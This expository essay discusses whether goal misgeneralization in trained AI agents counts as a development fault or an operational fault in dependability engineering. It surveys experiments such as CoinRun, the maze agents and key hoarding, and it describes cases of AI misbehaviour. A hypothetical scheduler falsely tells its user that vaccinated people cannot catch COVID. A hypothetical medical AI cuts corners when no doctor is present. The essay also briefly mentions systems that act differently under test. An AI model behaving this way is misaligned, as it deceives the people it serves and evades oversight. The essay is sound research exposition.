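# Development faults and operational faults in systems with learned objectives

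## Faults, life-cycle phases and learned objectives

Dependability engineering studies why computer systems fail and how to prevent those failures. Engineers in this field classify faults in several ways, including by when they arise. Development faults, such as a production defect in a chip, enter while people are building the system. Operational faults, such as a cosmic ray disturbing the same chip years later, arise while the system is in use. This distinction is useful because testing before release can catch the defect but can't prevent the later disturbance.

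Systems that learn their behaviour from data fit this scheme less easily. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an imaginary example. Developers train an AI scheduler to arrange the social life of Alice, who usually meets her friends in restaurants. The scheduler books tables, and Alice is content. When the COVID-19 pandemic begins, she wants video calls instead, but the scheduler keeps pushing restaurants and even tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus. Nothing in the scheduler has broken down. It still finds restaurants, proposes times and argues persuasively, but it does so in pursuit of the wrong goal.

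The fault may have entered during training, when the scheduler learned "book restaurants" instead of "book whatever Alice prefers", and gone unnoticed until the pandemic. Alternatively, the scheduler may have been sound for the world its developers had in mind, and the fault is the change in that world. Or the fault may be a failure to list a pandemic among the conditions the scheduler had to handle. The choice matters because each answer leads to a different repair and makes different people responsible.

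### From fault to failure

The vocabulary of faults, errors and failures comes mainly from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which drew on more than two decades of committee work on terminology. Its definitions start from a system's function, meaning what its makers intend it to do. A system delivers correct service when the service implements that function. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's total state, including stored information and ongoing computation, that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

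A fault causes an error, and an error may cause a failure. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, illustrates this chain with a programmer who writes a wrong instruction. The instruction is a *dormant* fault in the finished software, meaning that it is present but has not yet produced an error. When an input to the faulty component triggers the instruction, the fault becomes active and produces an error. Such an input is called the fault's *activation pattern*. The error may lead to further errors as the computation continues. The system fails if one of these errors reaches the point where users receive the service and causes the service to depart from what it should be.

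The chain can also stop early if a later step overwrites the bad value, the program never needs it, or redundancy masks it. It can extend too, because a component's failure counts as a fault in the larger system that contains it.

How long a fault stays dormant depends on the fault and on how people use the system. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the development faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that their activation depends on complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. A long record of good service is therefore weak evidence that a system contains no faults, since the conditions that would activate them may not have occurred yet.

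### When a fault arises and where it lies

The 2004 scheme divides a system's life into two phases, development and use. Development runs from the user's first concept to the decision that the system has passed all its acceptance tests and is ready to deliver service. Use begins with that acceptance. Acceptance is a decision people make about the system and need not change it, so the same code can be in development one day and in use the next.

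Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, one of which is the phase in which the fault arises. The others are the system boundary, the cause (natural or human), the dimension (hardware or software), the objective (malicious or not), the intent, the capability of the people involved, and persistence. Each viewpoint has two values, so 256 combinations are conceivable. Avižienis and colleagues consider 31 of them likely.

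A fault's phase is when it arises and its boundary is where it originates, though readers easily confuse the two. *Threats to dependability*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, defines development faults as those that arise during development or maintenance, and operational faults as those that arise during service delivery. It defines internal faults as those that originate inside the system boundary, and external faults as those that originate outside it and carry errors into the system through interaction or interference.

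| Phase | Boundary | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Internal | A software flaw such as an unchecked buffer; a production defect in a chip |
| Operation | Internal | Hardware that wears out |
| Operation | External | A cosmic ray; an operator's wrong input; an intruder's attack |
| Development | External | None in the taxonomy |

The worn-out hardware shows that an operational fault can be internal. The last row is empty because a development fault, once introduced, is inside the system, even though it comes from outside. Its source is the "development environment", which includes the developers, their tools, and their production and test facilities. For a learned system, the training data and the simulated worlds used in training belong most naturally to this environment, so a peculiarity of the training world can leave an internal fault in the system.

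Elements of the use environment cause external faults, also called *interaction faults*, by interacting with the system, so all such faults are operational. An external fault usually needs a *vulnerability*, an existing internal fault that allows the external one to harm the system. For example, an intruder may exploit an unchecked buffer, or radiation may cause errors because shielding is missing. The 2004 text is inconsistent about how strict this condition is. In one place a prior vulnerability is "necessary" for an external fault to cause an error, and in another interaction faults "usually" require one. Even under the weaker wording, an engineer who classes the pandemic as an external fault still has reason to look for an internal fault that made Alice's scheduler susceptible to it. That internal fault may well date from development, for example from training.

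### What the definitions leave to judgment

A fault is defined as a *judged* cause, rather than simply "the cause", because one can always ask why the programmer made the mistake or why the circuit failed, and then ask the same of the answer. Avižienis and colleagues explain the choice in their earlier report: "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion." Where the questioning stops depends on who is asking. A maintenance engineer, a repair shop, a developer and a semiconductor physicist may each name a different cause. The operator of Alice's scheduler might reasonably stop at the pandemic, while a machine-learning engineer would go back to the training data, and both would be using the word correctly. But if the fault can depend on the observer, so can its phase, and anyone who wants to use the classification to settle a dispute must first say whose viewpoint counts.

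Deciding whether a system has failed also takes judgment. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function as well as its written specification. If a service meets its specification but is unacceptable to its users, the specification itself contains a fault. They concede that people may recognise such failures only afterwards, from the consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A specification may be faulty because it describes the use environment incompletely, so the missing pandemic could count as a fault.

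Later writers often use narrower definitions. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026), which covers programs that run on a blockchain, defines a fault as an internal defect and a failure as an observable deviation from the specification. Under that definition, a change in the environment could never be a fault, so the question about Alice's scheduler would be settled without examining the scheduler. The broader 2004 wording leaves the question open. That wording also suits AI better, because developers can seldom fully specify what they want from a general-purpose model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the lack of an agreed definition of failure as one of the field's challenges.

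Lastly, the 2004 scheme treats maintenance as a development process. Maintenance covers every modification of a system during its use phase, whether repair or improvement. A fault that a maintainer introduces in the system's fourth year is therefore a development fault, a rule that will matter for updates to AI models. However, Avižienis and colleagues class *configuration faults*, which are wrong parameter settings, as operational even when they occur during maintenance on a running system, such as the introduction of a new software version on a network server. So conventional software already had cases near the line between the development and use phases.

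### The terms of machine learning

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers. A neural network stores what it learns in its *weights*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the network's nodes. *Training* repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Large general-purpose models first go through pre-training on very large amounts of data, then post-training. Post-training includes *fine-tuning* (further training on additional data, often for a particular task) and *reinforcement learning*, in which the training process rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the model's *policy*. A model is *frozen* if its weights do not change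 after acceptance.

*Deployment* is the process of putting a system into operational use. Acceptance is the decision to do this, and deployment is the work of carrying it out, which can be substantial. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on AI agents that operate computers, divides the life cycle into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. It separates deployment from creation because deployment connects what the model has learned to real authority, through accounts, tools and permissions. If an analyst merges the two stages, a bias from training becomes hard to distinguish from excessive permissions granted at release. The model and the system around it also have different boundaries, so a fault external to the model, such as a badly chosen permission, can be internal to the deployed system.

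*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model met in training and those it meets later. For a model that predicts a target $y$ from an input $x$, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses it as

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y).$$

The inequality covers both new kinds of input and changes in the right response to the same inputs. Alice's request, "Could you schedule a meeting with Bob?", is an example of the second, because the wording is the same in both years but the right answer is different. When a system acts in the world, the model's actions can also change which situations it encounters, even if the rules of the environment stay fixed.

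*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that a shift does not by itself establish a failure. Its importance depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes. In dependability terms, a shift that causes no error is not a fault of any kind, so anyone who calls the shift the fault has to show what error it caused in the particular system.

Dependability engineers had a related idea long before large neural networks. Avižienis and colleagues use *coverage* to mean how well the situations in which engineers analyse a system represent those it will actually face. They thought that checking this precisely would require more knowledge of the technology and its intended use than anyone can generally obtain. The difficulty is worse for chatbots, because users choose what to type partly in response to what the model has just produced. *Validity, Reliability,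 and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that one can write down a probability distribution over all possible conversations, but that this gives no assurance that future conversations will follow it.

Some distribution shifts matter more than others for learned goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) isolates the relevant kind with the example of a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, but in training the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" serves as a *proxy goal*. A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training there cannot discourage a mouse from heading for the corner. A maze is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more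 than a chosen amount $C$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes is distinguishing, as is a larger fraction $\beta$ of the deployment mazes. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one. If the only shift were that every maze had its walls repainted, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would be equal, as long as the paint had no bearing on where the cheese is.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

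*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a model that received correct feedback in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The correct feedback distinguishes it from *goal misspecification*, in which developers train a model on an objective that fails to capture what they want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that goal misgeneralization can occur even when the goal is perfectly specified, and that a system can have both problems at once. Later work relies on definitions from two 2022 papers.

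Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that trains on a reward $R$, which they call the *intended objective*, and then enters a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward $R'$, which they call the *behavioural objective*. In one of their cases, a game-playing agent runs past the coin it was rewarded for collecting. If an agent instead gets stuck or flails about, its capabilities have failed.

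The word "appearing" needs some discipline, and they supply it by comparing two explanations of the agent's trajectory $\tau$, the record of what it did. One explanation treats the policy as an agent optimising some reward. The other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

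Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are prior probabilities over possible rewards $R$ and possible devices $d$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there, meaning that its behavior is better explained as pursuing some goal than as the output of a device with no goal. Whether a policy meets this definition depends on the choice of priors.

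Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without reward functions, so their definition applies to any learning system. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if someone could tune it (by changing the prompt or fine-tuning it a little) to do the task well there, quickly compared with teaching it the task from scratch. They call its behaviour *consistent with a goal* if, without tuning, the behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally.

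The main disagreement is over capability. Suppose Alice's scheduler cannot set up a video call, and no quick adjustment would enable it to, but it keeps booking restaurants skilfully. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, since the reward is low and the conduct goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would not, because the scheduler cannot do what Alice wants; they would call it a failure of capability to generalise. Their stricter test is more useful for finding faults, since a system that lacks an ability needs a different repair from one that misuses its abilities. The test's weakness is the phrase "quickly tuned", which sets no threshold, and Shah and colleagues call their own definition of capability provisional.

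Both definitions rest on attributing goals to a trained network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that this attribution is more than a figure of speech and helps predict behaviour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession, and then offered every agent pairs of objects it had never faced together. They gave each object a single score per agent and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs they had held back, although nothing in the training required consistent preferences between objects. Values from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. These are small networks in toy mazes, but an observer can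 measure their behavioural objectives and use them for prediction.

Neither 2022 definition specifies when the fault entered the system. Both describe behavior in the new setting, so in dependability terms they treat goal misgeneralization as a failure mode and don't identify the fault behind it. Bengio and colleagues instead define it as "a training failure", which places the problem in development.

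Shah and colleagues' framework gives some support to that placement but also makes it harder to defend. Two settings of a network's weights can perform equally well on all the training data and behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's inductive biases and on chance. The two networks therefore already differ at acceptance, before any distribution shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly proves that if two goals have the same optimal actions throughout training but diverge sharply elsewhere, a training procedure that guarantees only robust capability may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

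Yet Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting. Before the pandemic, the scheduler's behaviour was equally consistent with "book restaurants" and "book whatever Alice prefers". Its behaviour ruled out one of those descriptions only in the new setting. A person who calls the wrong objective a development fault is therefore making a claim about the weights at acceptance that no one could have confirmed from the scheduler's behaviour up to that day.

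## How training can produce the wrong objective before release

If the wrong objective is a development fault, it must already be in the weights when the system is accepted. The system's behaviour before then can't show whether it is, but researchers can vary only the training while keeping the new environment fixed, and they can look inside trained networks. The results are strong evidence that the weights contain a fault before release, but weaker evidence that the fault is a stored goal.

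### One training score, several objectives

In Shah and colleagues' framework, two settings of the weights can perform equally well on the training data and still act differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends either on the random starting values of the weights or on the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some solutions before others.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training may select an agent with the wrong goal, but does not show how likely this is, which depends on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a proxy when the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal, or when it can be achieved more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

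### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues also gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was in a random accessible place, and the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin had some influence on its behavior.

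The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomising just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomising more reduced it further. All these agents faced the same kind of test level, so the differences in their behaviour must have come from training.

In the maze experiments, the agent was a mouse trained to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region around the corner during training reduced this error, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

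Another version of the maze removed position as a clue. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, then tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, favouring colour over shape, 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding occasions when it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. An objective is wrong only relative to what the designers intended. This agent has the wrong objective if they wanted it to reach lines, but the same weights work correctly if they wanted it to reach yellow things. The training data didn't distinguish between these goals, because the target was always a yellow line.

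In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys shown in its own inventory display.

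The researchers tested whether the CoinRun agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall. Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. When the researchers made the wall permeable, however, the actor walked straight through it every time it got there (n = 114). The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

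### What a few unusual levels are worth

A small calculation shows why 2% of levels can matter, and why it may not always be enough. Suppose an agent can learn either "go right" or "go to the coin", and that it carries out whichever it learns without mistakes. On an ordinary training level both policies earn 10. Now let the designers place the coin at random in a fraction $q$ of the levels, and let $b$ be the probability that an agent going right hits such a coin by luck. "Go to the coin" still earns 10 everywhere. "Go right" earns 10 on the ordinary levels and an average of $10b$ on the randomised ones. The gap in average return is

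$$10 - \big[(1-q)\cdot 10 + q \cdot 10b\big] = 10q(1-b).$$

For $q = 0$ the gap is zero whatever the value of $b$, and more training on the same levels will not change this. For $q = 0.02$ the gap is $0.2(1-b)$. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that an agent heading for one object in a small maze stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time. This makes $b = 0.2$ plausible, but it is only an illustration because CoinRun is a different game.

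| Fraction of levels randomised ($q$) | Gap in return | Gap if $b = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | $0.2(1-b)$ | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | $1-b$ | 0.8 |
| 1 | $10(1-b)$ | 8 |

The last row is what the go-right agent would lose if every level after release had a randomly placed coin. This is fifty times its training penalty of 0.16 at $q = 0.02$. Whether that penalty is enough to change what the agent learns depends on how close training gets to the best possible score. If the developers accept any agent within 0.5 of the maximum, a go-right agent passes when they randomise the coin's position in 2% of levels and fails when they randomise it in 10%.

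Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training can stop at any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the fraction $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels in training is at most $\varepsilon$, at least one such policy will pursue the proxy in deployment. Its return on the true goal in deployment will fall short of the best by more than $\beta C$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of distinguishing levels in deployment and $C$ is the minimum shortfall that makes a level count as distinguishing.

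Their experiments suggest that 2% is not a safe threshold. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in two of their three environments misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. They also tried training methods that seek out levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. In a maze with the cheese usually in the corner, all these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. Here again, a change in development removed the failure while the deployment levels stayed the same.

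An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contain some information about the right one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples throughout training and never for picking up a shield, but an agent that overvalued shields lost little reward in 25 steps. A second agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200.

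### Chance and training history

Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that chance can strongly affect what an agent learns to pursue. They repeated the yellow-line experiment in a simplified maze, training 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set both the starting weights and the training levels. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem.

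Agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel and get the same reward. Agents that happened to rely on green later pursued green things. So "colour over shape" was not quite the right description of the original result, at least in this simplified maze. The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and some behaved unlike any of the others. For example, only one combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line.

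Every agent in the yellow-line experiment had learned to reach the yellow line, and all of them would have passed acceptance tests on the training task. Since they behaved differently in the same test mazes, their weights must already have differed. This is about as direct as evidence for a dormant difference can be without inspecting the networks themselves.

Brown and Young (May 2026) went further and asked whether one can predict such preferences from how an agent was trained. They tested each of their 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including a colour and shapes that no agent had trained on. Their object scores, which correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-back pairs, rest on the assumption that an agent chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

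$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

This rule forces the preferences to be consistent. If an agent tends to choose $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$, it must also tend to choose $A$ over $C$.

Those scores came from watching the agents choose. For a forecast based on training alone, the researchers added agents that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze, making 298 in all. Their model summarises each agent in ten numbers $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes, and values an object with features $\phi$ at $\phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$, shared by all agents, describes how readily the networks learn each feature and which features they confuse. Training on a goal with features $\phi_g$, and no irrelevant objects, changes the numbers approximately as follows:

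$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi_g.$$

Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, $1/\tau$, and then stops. It moves $w$ only in the direction tied to the goal's features and any features the network confuses with them. Early goals persist because the values learned for unrelated features don't change. This is also why a second stage of training sometimes teaches the agent little. If the new goal has the same shape as the old one, the agent already values it highly, so the value of the new colour rises less before the object's total value reaches $1/\tau$.

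The model beat every alternative the researchers compared it with. Even when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. The order of the stages had real effects, but a version of the model that ignored order did nearly as well. Shape guided these agents more than colour did, the opposite of the original maze result, so inductive bias evidently doesn't favour the same features in every set-up. One weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek give good reason to think seeds matter.

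Suppose a researcher predicts from an agent's training that it will choose red crosses over blue rings, and it does so the first time it encounters the two together. The agent must already have had a stable property that would produce this choice, because the encounter cannot have created the preference. That preference is a fault only if the new situation was among those the system was meant to handle. Engineers can predict that a sound bridge will collapse under ten times its rated load, but this does not make the bridge defective. Forecasts of this kind also require someone to have tried similar agents in similar situations first, since the researchers fitted their model to the choices of other agents in unfamiliar mazes.

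### Bugs of coverage, and a disputed name

Hollander, who helped originate the standard method for checking chip designs, argues in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (July 2026) that goal misgeneralization is a coverage problem. The example is an imaginary medical AI that is careful when a doctor is present and cuts corners when none is. In training, the cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones. Although the reward was correct throughout, the system learned to be careful around doctors instead of with severe cases. The remedy is to treat severity and supervision as separate dimensions and run the system on the missing combination, a severe case with no doctor.

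This places the fault in development, since choosing which combinations to train and test on is development work. It also fits the CoinRun result, where the missing combination was a coin away from the end of the level. It is hard to know which dimensions to separate. Doctors and severity are easy to name once somebody has noticed the problem, and Hollander says specification faults are obvious after discovery and impossible to list in advance. The bug account is also limited, because Hollander excludes strategic deception, in which a system recognises that it is under test and adapts its behaviour to the test.

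Thinking of the problem as a bug helps with an objection that some alignment researchers have to the word "misgeneralization". They dislike it because it suggests that the system grasped the intended goal and then extended it wrongly. Evolution never gave people a concept of genetic fitness, so people who use contraception are not misapplying one. Likewise, an agent that learned to run right never had a goal about coins to extend. The word also covers two different conditions. A system may have a nearly correct concept that goes wrong in unusual cases, or a mixture of drives that happened to produce good behaviour in training.

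Programmers often say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what they planned. Dependability engineers likewise judge correct service against the intended function, and a learned objective can be called wrong in the same sense. The word is open to fair objection if the system never had the intended goal, but that objection strengthens the case for a development fault. Such a system lost nothing when its environment changed, so the defect dates from training.

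### Whether the examples are too simple

A more serious worry is that most of the evidence comes from small agents in toy games. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals may misgeneralise to some degree but points out that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. On this view, broader training and greater capability narrow the range of likely mistakes, much as they do in humans. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o about the key-hoarding strategy, and it correctly answered that collecting keys without opening chests would be pointless.

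The examples used in recent work give this objection some support. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues still illustrated goal misgeneralization with the coin agent. Hollander found no clear case of it in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's behaviour in tests. This may be because developers remove such cases wherever they find them.

Some examples come from larger systems. Shah and colleagues include InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave informative answers even when they were harmful. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, which plays Minecraft from images and is one of the largest open-source agents of its kind. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk and punched it to death. They class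 this as goal misgeneralization, though one could equally call it a capability failure, since the agent did not recognise the villager.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests Thorstad's point more closely, because it records what a model did near a useless key, whereas Thorstad asked GPT-4o about such keys. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square on a grid, with a prompt that explained what keys and doors do. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The effect was mild, however, as the model reached its goal in 98.9% of the runs, so the results don't show that key collecting had replaced the goal.

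Thorstad is probably right that broad training makes the crude cases rarer. How rare they become is hard to measure, because no one can retrain a frontier model hundreds of times with different seeds, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with their maze agents. But rarity doesn't change the phase in which a fault arises, just as a chip defect that affects one unit in a million is still a production defect.

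### Looking for the goal in the network

If the wrong objective is in the weights, it should be possible to find it there. The most detailed attempt is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examined a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. In new mazes, this agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

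About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of values that corresponds roughly to the maze. To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move where the routes diverge changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 values in the 128 channels, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected it more effectively, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found.

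The researchers located machinery for the *intended* goal, inside an agent that often fails to pursue it. Their result is sometimes misread as proof that they located a misgeneralised goal. The network could seek either the cheese or the corner, and circumstances such as the distance to the cheese influenced which it sought. Training can select a conditional policy of this kind, and the fault then lies more in how the policy switches between goals than in a single wrong goal.

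Other work supports the idea that small internal changes can redirect an agent. *Sparse fine-tuning* changes only a few of a network's weights. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports using it to isolate small sets of weights that determine which rewards an agent maximises in Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. An attempt to redirect the same agent by finding its representations of intermediate goals had little success. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to the internal plan of an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. The edits changed the agent's later route but not its goal.

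Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compare a language model before and after a harmful round of fine-tuning and pick out the internal features whose activity changed most. They then stimulate each feature artificially and have another model grade the output, to find which features cause the bad behaviour. This method can trace a fault to a particular stage of training, but it requires an earlier, healthy version of the model and some idea of what bad behaviour to look for.

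*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy whose fault a reader could see before any shift had occurred. The policy was a decision tree, so a person could read its rules. The training grid always had the goal in the top right corner and lava in the same position. The tree solved that grid, but its rules showed that it had not learned the general task of avoiding lava and reaching the goal. The test grids, with the goal and the lava moved, came afterwards. Inspection for a dormant fault should work this way, but it is possible only when the policy is small enough to read.

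### Whether the weights contain a goal at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that the network contains a definite goal. A mouse heading for cheese in a maze might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. Different internal mechanisms can also produce the same goal-directed behaviour. A goal may also depend partly on the environment. A mouse that searches only for "something yellow" is searching for cheese if the yellow things around it are cheese.

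They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

Attributing an objective to a language model is even harder. Someone observing an animal can start from a short list of likely drives, such as feeding and fleeing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that no comparable list exists for language models, and that several sets of beliefs and goals may predict a system's behaviour equally well, with no fact about which set it really has.

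The experiment is the weakest part of this case. The networks only sorted points into classes, so it is doubtful that they had goals in any interesting sense. They also certainly differed, because each performed the task it had learned. The classifier's failure therefore shows only that the difference was hard to read from raw weights.

The philosophical argument is stronger, but a test proposed in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) partly answers it, because the observer does not need to know the agent's goal to use it. An agent intends to get the coin if it would behave differently were it guaranteed the coin whatever it did. The standard CoinRun agent would behave the same, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does adapt when the coin moves. The test can therefore show that an agent lacks the intended objective, even if nobody can say precisely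 which objective it learned instead.

A development fault doesn't require a stored goal. Engineers call a wrong instruction in a conventional program a fault, even though the instruction has no goal. Once the weights are frozen, the network computes a fixed rule that maps observations to actions or action probabilities. The CoinRun agent's response to a coin in mid-level was therefore settled at acceptance, although no coin had yet appeared there to activate the fault. Shah and colleagues' definition is compatible with this because it doesn't require an internal representation of a goal.

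The more specific claim, that the fault is a single wrong *objective* an engineer could identify and replace, is harder to defend. The CoinRun actor and critic implied different objectives, and the maze agent had at least two. Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the outside world also still partly holds. In a world where coins always lie at the right-hand end, "go right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same behavior, and an engineer can't tell from the agent's weights alone which world it was built for.

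## How a change of environment brings the wrong objective out

If a frozen model worked last month and fails today, something outside the model must have changed, because its weights are the same. That change does not prove that the fault is also outside the model. The case for calling goal misgeneralization an operational fault, which has support among engineers who certify safety-critical systems, depends on assuming that it is.

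### The case for an operational fault

Alice's scheduler gave correct service as long as restaurants suited her, and nobody changed it between the last good booking and the first bad one. The pandemic came from the use environment, during use, so it could count as an external operational fault under the 2004 scheme, like a cosmic ray that disturbs a chip with no defects.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues fits this argument better because something in the environment misbehaves. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, a partner bot that visited them in the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after the bot left. The researchers then substituted an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and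 was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included its past rewards. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The same weights therefore produced correct service, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, or no competence at all, depending on the environment.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aviation, rail and car engineers, explicitly treats such changes as faults. It uses the same definition of a fault as the 2004 taxonomy and lists two categories of fault that can appear during operation: operating conditions inconsistent with those considered in training, and adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to make the model err.

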